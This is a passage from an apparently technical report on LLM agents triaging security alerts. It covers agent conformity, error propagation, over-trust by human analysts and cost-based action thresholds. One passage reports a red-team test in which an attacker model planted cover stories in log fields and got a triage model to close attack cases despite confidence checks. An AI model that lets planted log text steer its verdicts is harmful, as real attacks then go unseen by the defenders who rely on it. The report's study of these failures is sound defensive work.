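Confidence scores can also rise between stages. In Eilertsen and colleagues' paper, a sample summary gives a confidence of 0.5 that someone was scanning the server. The sample verdict repeats the explanation almost word for word but gives a confidence of 0.7, and nothing in the explanation justifies the higher figure. The samples are shortened and may come from different runs, so they don't prove that the score rose between stages.

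### Agreeing with an earlier agent

Suppose one agent wrongly labels the laptop's upload a scheduled backup, and a second agent receives that label together with the records. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes two failure modes that could lead the second agent to the same error. In conformity bias, agents reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating the evidence independently. In monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, even if they never exchange a message. Hiding the first agent's answer from the second prevents conformity, but overcoming a shared weakness requires a different model or a different source of evidence.

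Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, measured conformity in 12 openly available models. Each model received a question along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The nine sets of tasks included line-length comparisons, science questions and logic puzzles, but no security data. The models gave up their own answer for the wrong one in 13.3% of trials. Asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 6.7%.

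The rate also depended on how the prompt described the other participants. It rose to an average of 16.7% when the prompt placed them in the model's own group, which could be AI assistants, the same family of models or simply "Group Blue". It was 17.4% when they were described as AI assistants, compared with 11.8% for humans. This is a concern for a chain of agents, where the earlier answers come from other AI systems.

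One dissenting agent may not be enough to prevent the error, although a single ally sharply reduces conformity in humans. Soffer and colleagues found that models still followed the wrong majority in 16.4% of trials when one participant from their own group gave the right answer, and in 21.4% when that participant belonged to the other group.

These rates do not apply directly to a SOC. *CONCAT* (2026), which proposes a way to assemble teams of agents, notes that conformity studies mostly use unanimous or controlled opposition and rarely a mixture of right and wrong answers. An orchestrator may receive only one or two earlier verdicts and records that contradict them. It could conform less often than the models in the experiment, or more often if the records are hard to interpret.

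Repeated discussion can spread an error among agents. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes seven agents that split four to three over how spiders behave around people. Over several rounds, a plausible but weak explanation gained support, and the group settled on the wrong answer. One agent began with the right answer at a confidence of 0.63 and ended with the wrong one at 0.80. This is a single example, but it shows why agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than agreement between agents that worked separately.

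### Wrong verdicts that the system keeps

The errors described so far affect one case, but an orchestrator with long-term memory can carry an error into later cases. Nie and colleagues describe security agents that keep earlier findings in a searchable database. Such a memory could save a SOC much work, because benign triggers recur and analysts would not have to explain the same scheduled scan every week.

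Suppose in March the orchestrator wrongly dismisses the finance laptop's alert as a backup, and stores the verdict that this program may upload to this address. In April, the same program uploads more stolen files. The stored verdict closes the new alert without a search, so nobody collects the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. After 30 such alerts, the case history contains 30 dismissals that all rest on the March mistake. A later stage that counts them as precedents would have even more reason to dismiss the next alert.

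Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. In its main test, AIDA dismissed 1,017 alerts, seven of them wrongly. If a SOC had stored these verdicts, each of the seven wrong ones could have caused every later matching alert to be closed too.

If an attacker keeps setting off alerts, a system without a memory investigates each one anew. With a false-negative rate of 3.1%, AIDA would miss three alerts in a row about 0.003% of the time if its misses were independent. If the system instead reuses a stored verdict for later alerts that match the first, missing the first is enough to miss all three. The real difference is smaller, because a system that misjudges one alert will often misjudge similar ones, but a new investigation may still find new evidence.

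### How far errors travel in experiments

Researchers can measure propagation by running the same case with and without a deliberate error and comparing the outputs. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Local Errors to System Failures* with three Qwen models, the largest of which has 122 billion parameters. They ran each model in six arrangements of agents, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a mesh. The main tests did not use security data. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

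Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when all the agents received the same factual error, but by only about two to four points when one agent received it. The largest model was the most accurate when no agent received an error, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when all its agents received the same one. The loss also depended on how the agents were arranged. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the shared error reduced accuracy from 38% to 8% in the mesh but only from 34% to 28% in an arrangement with feedback.

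The agents struggled with these questions even without an inserted error, so the exact losses would differ in a SOC. An error did far less damage when other agents still had correct input, which is more useful to know than the exact losses. If only one stage of an investigation searches the logs, all later stages depend on its results. A wrong query there is probably more like the shared error than the isolated one, even though only one agent made it.

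Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that later stages can also reduce errors. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, such as vaccines and the Roman Empire, again without security data. Each agent after the first revised the earlier answers. A score from 0 to 1 measured how poorly reference facts supported the claims in each answer. In three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last.

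The improvement may come from the models rather than the additional stages. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama third. Llama's average score matches the third agent's to six decimal places. The fall from 0.42 to 0.27 could therefore mean only that Llama does better on this measure.

The revisions also removed correct information. As claims passed from one agent to the next, 55% were corrected or weakened, 7% became worse, and 15% were deleted or overcorrected. Factual accuracy fell from 79% to 77%. Losing a few details does little harm in an encyclopaedia-style answer, but in an alert investigation, one of them may be the line that shows a script opening the password file.

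### Finding where an error began

A later stage can magnify an error, so the stage with the largest drop in quality is not always the one where the error began. REPA, a method proposed by Yu and colleagues, compares a faulty run with a reference run of the same case. It then subtracts from each agent's decline in quality the part that earlier agents' declines explain, and selects the agent with the largest remainder.

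Suppose that the quality score of the queries drops by 0.30 and that of the summary by 0.50. If the summary normally dropped 1.5 times as far as the queries in earlier test runs, bad queries explain 0.45 of the summary's 0.50 drop. That leaves an unexplained drop of 0.05 for the summary and 0.30 for the queries, so the method selects the query stage.

When researchers disabled one agent in an exploratory test, REPA found the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that looked only at each agent's own change. A SOC could use REPA on replayed cases, but a live alert usually has no reference run for comparison.

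### What limits propagation, and at what cost

Source labels make it easier to notice when two findings come from the same evidence. Ordinary software can mark each item with the tool and query that produced it, the machine and period the query covered, and whether the item is a raw record, a summary or a model's conclusion. At the verdict stage, the labels could then show that a "high risk" rating came from a feed match that had already been counted, or that the records belonged to another laptop. AIDA's ledger records which operation produced each entry, and the Adversary checks whether the facts in a proposed verdict appear there. Labels also matter because logs contain text written by attackers, which can influence a model that treats it as evidence.

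Labels add to the model's input. If an investigation collects 40 items and each label takes 30 tokens, each stage that reads all of them processes another 1,200 tokens. For comparison, AIDA used about 34,000 tokens per alert in total. The engineering work is probably the larger burden, because each tool describes its results differently and some vendors do not disclose which feeds they use.

The wording of a label can also bias the verdict. When Soffer and colleagues told models that they belonged to Group Blue, the models followed a wrong majority from Group Green in only 4.2% of trials, although the colours meant nothing. It may therefore be safer to label the evidence in the prompt and keep the agents' names in a separate log for human reviewers.

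A system should also record failed searches separately from empty ones, as AIDA does. The workflow from Eilertsen and colleagues records whether each query ran and whether it returned any rows, but it keeps this information for troubleshooting. The information can only prevent an error if it also reaches the verdict stage. Telling failed searches from empty ones requires software that interprets each tool's error messages, and repeating the failed searches adds delay. If a search keeps failing, the case may have to go to an analyst. The log also has to include the query itself, because a query that ran correctly on the wrong machine would not be recorded as a failure.

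Giving the final verdict stage access to raw records guards against omissions in a summary. The stage can then open the original lines behind the claims its decision depends on and search for lines the summary left out. This takes more tokens and time, and long logs may still have to be read in parts. AIDA gives only partial access, because its software reduces each record to selected fields before adding it to the ledger.

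A SOC may not need to give every stage all the evidence. Yu and colleagues compared giving retrieved articles to all agents, to those at the start of the workflow, and to one agent that REPA selected. Giving them to the selected agent used 55% to 60% of the tokens needed to give them to all agents. Accuracy fell by two points with one model and by more than that with a third, but rose by four points with another. With all three models, giving the articles to the selected agent used fewer tokens and was more accurate than giving them to the agents at the start. The selected agent was not always the final one, so the experiment supports choosing carefully which agent receives the evidence rather than always using the same position.

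Expiry dates limit how long a wrong verdict can close later alerts. If a SOC stores 1,000 benign verdicts and renews each after 30 days, it repeats about 33 investigations a day. At AIDA's price of $0.11 each, that costs less than $4 a day. Renewing them every week would cost about $16 a day and cut the maximum time an error could last from 30 days to seven. Analysts would also have to deal with any false alarms the repeat investigations raised.

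A renewal can correct a wrong verdict only if the new investigation can reach a different one. The orchestrator should therefore retrieve current records and not receive the old verdict, which it might repeat. Some verdicts also need to lapse before their expiry date. If the program on the finance laptop changes or the address gets a new owner, the verdict from March no longer describes the activity that set off the alert.

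## Over-trust by the analysts who review the model's verdicts

Many SOCs rely on a human analyst to catch the errors that remain at the end of an investigation. The analyst reads the orchestrator's verdict and accepts or overturns it. This safeguard works only if the analyst overturns most of the wrong verdicts and few of the right ones. Most studies of security assistants have usually measured speed or other outcomes instead.

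### Too much trust and too little

Reliance means acting on a system's output. According to Liu and Gao's summary of research on people and machines, reliance is appropriate when people's trust matches the system's reliability. Over-reliance, or misuse, is trusting the system more than its reliability warrants. Disuse, which false alarms often cause, is rejecting the system more often than its record justifies.

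*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) uses two related terms from Parasuraman and Manzey's review of aviation, medicine and military work to describe how over-reliance comes about. Complacency is a general tendency to lean on automated advice, and automation bias is the tendency to adopt it without checking independently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people with automation bias discount information that contradicts the system. Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both tendencies to how people divide their attention, and found that people skip checks more often when they have a lot to do.

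Over-reliance leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the orchestrator wrongly recommends isolating the finance laptop and the analyst approves. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the orchestrator wrongly dismisses the laptop's alert and closes the case without showing it to the analyst. Careful review can prevent errors of commission, but it cannot catch alerts that the analyst never sees.

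### Six wrong recommendations in a shift

Suppose an analyst reviews 200 recommendations in a shift, and 3% of them, or six, are wrong. If the analyst catches 30% of these errors, they will correct about two and let about four through.

Rare errors are hard to catch because 97 checks in 100 will only confirm the model's verdict. Analysts also lack the time to check everything. An analyst who receives 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each. Li and colleagues reported 10 to 20 minutes for a high-severity alert, and at that rate repeating every investigation would take at least 33 hours, so the analyst has to choose which verdicts to check.

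The orchestrator also looks more accurate to the analyst than it is. Two corrections in 200 verdicts would imply an error rate of 1%, when the actual rate is 3%. If chance determines whether the analyst catches each error, the analyst will notice none in about 12% of shifts.

Overturning more verdicts can also introduce errors, because 194 of the 200 are right. An analyst who wrongly overturns 1% of those 194 adds about two errors, as many as the review corrected.

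A written justification may not help the analyst spot wrong verdicts. According to research that Liu and Gao cite, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. If the orchestrator writes that an upload "is consistent with a scheduled backup", the analyst has nothing specific to check unless it also gives the backup job's name and start time, which the analyst can look up in seconds.

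Fluent argument can also persuade people of wrong answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations with a language model to a one-line statement of the model's answer. The conversations changed people's minds much more often, but the model was little more persuasive when it argued for the right answer than when it argued for a wrong one.

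### Assistants tested in security work

The study closest to daily practice is *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026), which describes an assistant that queries a university SOC's tools and drafts a report with a verdict. Two researchers who worked in the SOC as entry-level analysts processed eight real tickets, each once by hand and once with the assistant, and timed each run.

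The reported time saving is about 40%, but the published times total 105 minutes by hand and 68 minutes with the assistant, a saving of 36%. The assistant cut the time by 56% on the four tickets that had already been solved by hand, but by only 4% on the four where it was used first, partly because one of those required a lot of manual decoding. Familiarity with the ticket therefore explains much of the difference.

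The study also describes one wrong verdict that a researcher corrected. An alert reported a possible SQL injection that used the REVERSE function. The assistant relied on the alert's wording and VirusTotal's results, called the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the server. When the researcher told it to inspect the traffic, it found a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name. This shows that review can work, but Banstola and colleagues did not count the wrong verdicts they missed. They had also built the assistant, so they knew its weaknesses better than most analysts would.

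Analysts who can choose how to use a language model might not ask it for verdicts at all. Ndichu and colleagues summarise a field study in which 45 analysts at one organisation sent GPT-4 3,090 queries over ten months. The largest group of queries, 31%, was about commands, and 22% were about writing and editing. The study measured usage, so it doesn't show whether the analysts worked faster or more accurately, or noticed wrong answers.

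The larger controlled trials come from Microsoft and test its own product, Security Copilot. In a 2023 trial with 149 novices, users were 26% faster and 7% more accurate. Ndichu and colleagues class it as an unblinded evaluation by the vendor. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), co-written by a Microsoft researcher, reports that accuracy rose by 35% and time fell by 30%, but it studied administrators rather than SOC analysts. Speed and overall accuracy are poor measures of over-trust, because an assistant that is usually right will raise average accuracy even if people accept everything it suggests.

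*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined accuracy and how people changed their answers. At CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, 34 people classified emails as phishing or legitimate, and 24 people, none of them professional analysts, classified network traffic as normal or an intrusion. With a language model's help, the average F1 rose from 0.81 to 0.84 for emails and from 0.65 to 0.77 for traffic. The traffic group always worked alone first, so practice may account for some of its gain.

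Across both tasks, participants replaced a wrong answer with the model's right one in 28 cases. Under-reliance was more common than over-reliance, since participants kept a wrong answer despite right advice in 14 cases and gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one in eight. In the email task, participants were more likely to follow the model when it worded its answer confidently, and Tariq and colleagues observed that this led them to accept such answers even when they were wrong.

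### Wrong verdicts in a phishing queue

The most direct evidence on whether analysts correct wrong advice also comes from Microsoft. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested the company's agent for sorting emails that employees report as suspicious. Bono paid 167 outside security analysts to classify 25 emails each, and paid more for fast and accurate work. One group had no help and received the emails in random order. Another group saw the agent's verdicts, could open its justifications, and received the emails it had labeled malicious before the rest.

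The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono created some by reversing the verdict on some emails and attaching a plausible justification. For a malicious email that impersonated Microsoft 365, for example, he used the justification that the agent had written for a harmless Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's queue contained one wrong "malicious" verdict and one wrong "not malicious" verdict.

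The table shows the share of analysts who classified each type of email wrongly.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", right | 12% | 18% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", right | 14% | 35% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed the attack almost three times as often as analysts without the agent. Correct "not malicious" verdicts prevented many false alarms. The differences for "malicious" verdicts were not statistically significant.

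Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the "malicious" verdicts without checking them. Each analyst saw only one wrong "malicious" verdict, so the data are too limited to be sure. The result is compatible with these wrong verdicts having no effect on the error rate, but also with their raising it by about 25 percentage points.

The order of the emails may also explain part of the 29-point difference for wrong "not malicious" verdicts. Analysts with the agent saw these emails in a long run of harmless ones, while the other group saw its emails in random order. Some analysts with the agent may have missed the attack because they had stopped expecting one. A third group had the sorted queue without the verdicts and could have settled this, but Bono does not report its error rates for these emails. The trial also can't separate the effect of the verdict from that of the justification, because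 the same analysts received both.

Whether showing the verdicts was worthwhile depends on how much more harmful a missed attack is than a false alarm. In a queue with 19 harmless emails and one attack that the model wrongly dismissed, showing the verdicts would prevent about four false alarms and cause about 0.3 additional missed attacks. It would therefore do more harm than good only if a missed attack were more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm, which could easily be true of a phishing email that leads to a break-in.

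Bono argues instead that because analysts mostly agree with "not malicious" verdicts, the SOC should let the agent close those emails without review, as Microsoft's product already does. This saves a great deal of time. But the analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict still caught 54% of the attacks, and nobody would have caught any of them if the agent had closed the emails.

### What larger experiments add

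In *Bias in the Loop*, a study outside security, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and the correction of wrong suggestions. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, with the original table shown next to each figure. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves and planted errors in them.

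People in the experiment caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. In a SOC, a mistyped address resembles the first type, and a verdict based on a misreading of what a log field records resembles the last. The 30% catch rate in the example of the 200 recommendations is therefore plausible for errors that take expertise to recognise, but probably too low for simple ones. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show how many of these errors people would have made without them.

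Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. Beck and colleagues emphasise that this requirement made people accept more wrong suggestions, but it also made them reject fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. A SOC that requires a written reason for every overturned verdict might see the same trade-off. A small bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

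Half of the participants began with three wrong suggestions in a row, but this made them no more careful afterwards. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that this may be because people need to be told that the advice was wrong. In these experiments, participants answered questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for one of the answers. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the model that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right.

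These questions were much harder to check than most alerts. In a preliminary test, people got 47% of them right, about the same as guessing, and they had no logs to consult. The rates should not carry over to a SOC, but the need for feedback probably does, because analysts seldom learn that a dismissal they accepted was wrong.

### Experts doing their own work

Some evidence suggests that over-trust is weaker among professionals. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, tried to explain why nine of the studies they reviewed found automation bias and four did not. All four that found none had tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine that found it had similar participants and tasks, but their evidence was much weaker. Most of the other six had used crowd workers, who had no stake in the decisions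 and earned more by finishing quickly, or experts on tasks unrelated to their jobs.

The few studies compared here also differed in other ways, so expertise may not be the cause. Bono's participants were security analysts doing a realistic task, and wrong "not malicious" verdicts still had a large effect on them. But the emails came from a company they did not work for, and an attack they missed would have harmed nobody, so analysts who protect their own organisation may be more careful.

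Analysts may also be more rushed. Ziadeh and Knoche blame the crowd workers' behaviour on the incentive to get through many items quickly, and analysts in any SOC with a long queue have the same incentive. But it is not certain that time pressure increases over-trust. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, cites one experiment in which people relied on automation more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less.

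### Distrust after false alarms

An analyst who reviews escalated alerts gets an impression of the orchestrator that doesn't match its error rates. Even with AIDA's low error rates, a SOC where ten of 10,000 daily alerts are attacks would get about twelve false alarms for every attack. The analyst could start to distrust the escalations, which contain nearly all the attacks, and never see the mistaken dismissals. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even though it outperformed humans.

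People can also reject good advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment on how concern for one's image affects the use of AI. Participants in the treatment group followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and their performance fell by 2.7 points. They knew the recommendations were 85% accurate, but replaced them with their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. An analyst who wants to look independent could make the same mistake, so a SOC should not judge its analysts by how often they overturn the orchestrator's verdicts.

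### Making review more reliable

The simplest remedy is to tell analysts how accurate the orchestrator is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations among the possible ways to reduce automation bias. In his trial, Bono told the analysts that "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and "not malicious" verdicts about 95% of the time, but 46% of them still accepted the wrong dismissal. An overall accuracy rate doesn't help an analyst work out which dismissals are wrong.

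Asking analysts to judge a case before they see the verdict has better support. Liu and Gao cite research in which this reduced over-reliance. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people who first formed their own hypothesis used AI more appropriately and decided more accurately. The main drawback is that analysts have to investigate each case as if there were no orchestrator.

Disagreements then take up more time. Working without the agent, Bono's analysts caught 83% of the attacks the agent had wrongly dismissed, but they also called 35% of the harmless emails malicious. At those rates, in a queue with 19 harmless emails and one wrongly dismissed attack, about one in nine of their disagreements with the agent would be a real attack. A SOC could reserve this method for cases where a wrong verdict would do serious harm, such as alerts from the computers that control all user accounts.

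Showing analysts the conflicting evidence before the verdict takes less work. For the finance laptop, the screen could begin with the script that opened the saved passwords, and only then show the orchestrator's verdict that the upload was a backup. Research on this is inconclusive. Ziadeh and Knoche found studies in which people who saw evidence against a recommendation felt better informed and thought longer about the recommendation, but also a study in which such evidence only added to their workload. The method also fails if the orchestrator didn't find the conflicting evidence, for example because it searched the wrong machine.

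Planted test cases can provide the feedback that analysts otherwise lack. The SOC adds alerts with known answers to the queue, attaches deliberately wrong verdicts to them, and afterwards tells the analyst which ones they were. If it plants four in each shift of 200 alerts, the analyst will have seen 80 after 20 shifts, and a measured catch rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

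The planted errors have to resemble the orchestrator's real ones. If they are as easy to spot as the spelling errors in Beck and colleagues' experiment, the SOC will overestimate how many real errors its analysts catch. The SOC should also tell analysts when they have wrongly overturned a correct verdict, because feedback only about the orchestrator's mistakes could turn over-trust into disuse. Jones and colleagues' results support feedback in general, but their participants received it after every conversation, and nobody seems to have tested whether a few planted cases per shift are enough.

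These methods don't cover the alerts that the orchestrator closes by itself. To check those, the SOC has to reopen a sample of dismissals. A random sample is a poor way to find individual attacks. In the SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, a random check of 100 dismissals a day would include one of AIDA's missed attack alerts only about once in 300 days.

Random samples are more useful for measuring the error rate, though they need to be large. If reviewers find no attacks in 3,000 random dismissals, the SOC can be 95% confident that fewer than one dismissal in 1,000 is wrong, assuming the reviewers recognise every attack. With nearly 10,000 dismissals a day, that would still allow almost ten missed attack alerts daily.

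The SOC can find more errors by also sampling the riskiest dismissals more heavily, such as those made after a search found nothing. It should hide the orchestrator's verdict on every alert it reopens and mix those alerts into the ordinary queue, because a reviewer who knows that an alert was dismissed already knows the verdict.

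## When a verdict is good enough to act on

Before cutting a computer off the network, an orchestrator should consider both the verdict and how much harm it would do to isolate a clean computer or leave a compromised one connected. The same evidence can justify isolating a laptop but not a hospital server, so an orchestrator should not respond to every "malicious" verdict in the same way.

### The action threshold

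Let *p* be the probability that an event is an attack. Let *F* be the harm from a needless action, such as the work an employee loses while a harmless laptop is offline. Let *L* be the harm from missing an attack, measured as the damage that acting would have prevented minus the disruption it would have caused.

Acting is a mistake only if the event is benign, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × F. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the event is an attack, so its expected cost is *p* × L. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

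*p* × L > (1 − *p*) × F, or *p* > F ÷ (F + L).

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. The table applies the rule to two hypothetical machines, using the probabilities of 2.7% and 73% from the finance laptop. The harms are in arbitrary units.

| | Finance laptop | Hospital server |
|---|---|---|
| Needless isolation (F) | 1 | 400 |
| Missed attack (L) | 20 | 100 |
| Threshold | 4.8% | 80% |
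| Expected cost at 2.7%: isolate / leave connected | 0.97 / 0.54 | 389 / 2.7 |
| Expected cost at 73%: isolate / leave connected | 0.27 / 14.6 | 108 / 73 |

If the probability of an attack is 2.7%, the SOC should leave both the laptop and the server connected. If it is 73%, the SOC should isolate only the laptop.

When the probability is exactly at the 4.8% threshold, 20 out of 21 isolations would hit a harmless laptop. This is acceptable under the rule only because F is so small. If employees who keep losing their connection start working on private computers instead, F is larger than the lost working time and the threshold should be higher.

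The SOC can leave the laptop connected at 2.7% and still escalate the alert, because escalation has its own threshold. If a needless escalation takes 0.05 units of an analyst's time, that threshold is about 0.25%, so the SOC should keep investigating. In the earlier example, one more lookup raised the probability to 73%.

Few organisations know F and L in money. *Survivor* (2019), which describes a system for responding to intrusions, rates costs with words such as "low" and "high" because it assumes that accurate asset values and records of past intrusions are missing. A SOC that can't put a price on either mistake can often still judge whether one costs many times more than the other. If the chance of a real attack is 2.7%, isolation is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs more than 36 times as much as a needless isolation. At 73%, it is worthwhile unless a needless isolation costs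 more than 2.7 times as much as a missed attack.

Loss figures make it possible to calculate a specific threshold. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) calculates one of 21.9% for MGM Resorts, an American casino company. This matches a containment cost of $15 million divided by the expected loss of $92.58 million times a 73.9% chance that the attacker can exploit the weakness. The rule is slightly different because it assumes containment costs the same whether or not the attack is real. In the paper's model, the estimated probability of an attack passed the threshold after 58 seconds. With a higher chance of exploitation, the threshold fell to 17.6% and the model isolated the network after 15 seconds. The accuracy of the detection tools affected how quickly the estimate reached the threshold, but not the threshold itself.

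### What a stated confidence is worth

The rule works only if the probability is calibrated. If an orchestrator assigns a 90% probability to events that are attacks in only 60% of cases, isolating the hospital server would appear to cost 40 units and inaction 90. The true expected costs are 160 and 60, so the orchestrator would wrongly isolate the server. On the laptop, the same overconfidence would not change the decision, because 60% and 90% are both far above the threshold.

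To check calibration, a SOC can group past verdicts by their stated confidence and calculate what share of each group were attacks. If the stated confidence consistently differs from the observed rate, ordinary software can replace the first with the second. This takes more cases than many SOCs have. If 73 of 100 past events in a group were attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 81%, too wide a range to tell whether the group falls below the server's threshold of 80%.

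Language models' stated confidence did poorly in the tests in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026). Canale had the models triage alerts from a simulation of a large company's networks, based on Google's public descriptions of its own systems. The tests measured confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Perfect forecasts score 0, and stating 50% every time scores 0.25. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small Google model, scored 0.25, and the more capable Gemini 4 scored 0.18. The Brier score also depends on how well a model tells attacks from benign events, so Gemini 4's lower score doesn't prove that its confidence was well calibrated.

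Several small models that Canale trained on labelled alerts stated a confidence of 0.9 in every answer, because every training example had contained that value. The system allowed a model to close an alert only at a confidence of at least 0.9, so this threshold never prevented these models from closing one. One of them closed every alert for 15 of the 25 detected attacks whose outcome depended on its verdict.

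An attacker can also get past a confidence requirement. In another of Canale's tests, a second model played an attacker who could write text into some log fields and try again after seeing only the verdict. It invented cover stories, such as a debugging session with a ticket number. Within eight attempts, it got flash-lite to close 56% of the 27 attack cases that flash-lite had not closed without manipulation. When closing a case also required a confidence of 0.9 and a moderate risk score, the attacker still succeeded in 30% of them.

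Canale suggests using the probability the model assigns internally to its verdict, calibrated on alerts kept out of training, instead of the number the model writes, but did not test this. A SOC cannot use such a figure as *p* in the rule until it has checked the figure against its own cases.

### A threshold tested without analysts

A cost-based threshold can have a large benefit, at least in theory. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) applied the rule to escalation. They assumed that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1 ÷ 11, or 9.1%.

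The experiment used UNSW-NB15, a public collection of laboratory network traffic, and treated each connection as an alert. Two conventional classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest, estimated the probability of an attack instead of a language model. The table shows the results under three escalation rules.

| Classifier | Escalate when the probability is at least | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
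|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50%, uncalibrated | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | 70%, uncalibrated | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | 9.1%, calibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | 50%, uncalibrated | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | 70%, uncalibrated | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | 9.1%, calibrated | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

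Chowdhury and Tanvir describe the three rules as three screens that an analyst might see. The 70% rule represents analysts who trust a displayed confidence too much and escalate only when it is high. No analyst took part, and fixed cut-offs determined every decision, so the results show only what happens if analysts behave this way. The paper also describes a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners, partly in the past tense, but it leaves that study to future work and reports no results from it.

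The simulation can't show how much calibration contributed either, because the 9.1% rule changed both the threshold and the probabilities. The lower threshold probably explains most of the gain. A safety rule also escalated any alert with a calibrated probability between 45% and 55%, but it couldn't change any decisions because the 9.1% rule already escalated those alerts. Chowdhury and Tanvir didn't compare their rule with escalating every alert, which would have missed no attacks.

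Even a well-supported threshold for escalation would not transfer to containment, because a needless containment costs much more than a needless escalation.

### What each response disrupts

F depends on whether the SOC can reverse the response, how many people and systems the response affects, and what else it triggers. The table compares four common responses.

| Response | How to reverse it | Reach | Possible side effects |
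|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Remove the block | Everyone who needs a service at that address | Legitimate services that share the address become unreachable |
| Disable an account | Enable it again | One person, or every program that runs under the account | Scheduled jobs fail |
| Isolate a host | Reconnect it | One employee for a laptop, possibly a whole organisation for a server | Transfers break off and dependent systems stop |
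| Delete a file | Restore a copy, if there is one | Every program that needs the file | Investigators lose evidence |

The same response can be much more disruptive on one machine than on another. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested automated defenders on a practice network and gave each type of host an availability rating from 1 to 5. The defender's penalty for shutting down an application was the host's full rating, while the penalty for restricting its network connections was half that. An outside party supplied the ratings, and the factor of one half is an assumption, but the method makes a defender account for both the machine and the severity of the response.

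Having a milder option can change whether a drastic response is justified. Suppose the SOC could block the hospital server's connection to one suspicious address instead of isolating the whole server. A needless block would cause 5 units of loss, and a justified one would prevent 60 of the 100 units of loss from an attack. At a 73% probability of attack, the block has an expected loss of about 31, compared with 73 for doing nothing and 108 for isolation. Having the block available also raises the probability of attack needed to justify isolation from 80% to about 91%.

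An action can do permanent harm even if it is easy to reverse. If the orchestrator isolates the server that delivers laboratory results and an engineer reconnects it 20 minutes later, a doctor who had to treat a patient without a result may already have chosen the wrong drug. F has to include such harm.

The damage from a needless action often builds up gradually, so reversing the action quickly can limit it. If isolating the server did 20 units of damage in the first three minutes and 400 over an hour, a SOC that could reliably correct mistakes within three minutes could act at a probability of 17% instead of 80%. It could not rely on that lower threshold if a single missing result in the first minute could kill someone.

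### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

In April 2025, automated security measures locked employees of many organisations out of their accounts in Microsoft Entra ID, a service that manages sign-ins. Field Effect's *Issue in Microsoft's "leaked credentials" feature triggers widespread lockouts* (2025) dates the first alerts to the evening of 18 April. The alerts were for credentials reportedly found on the dark web or elsewhere, and they triggered the lockouts, although administrators said that the passwords were not used anywhere else.

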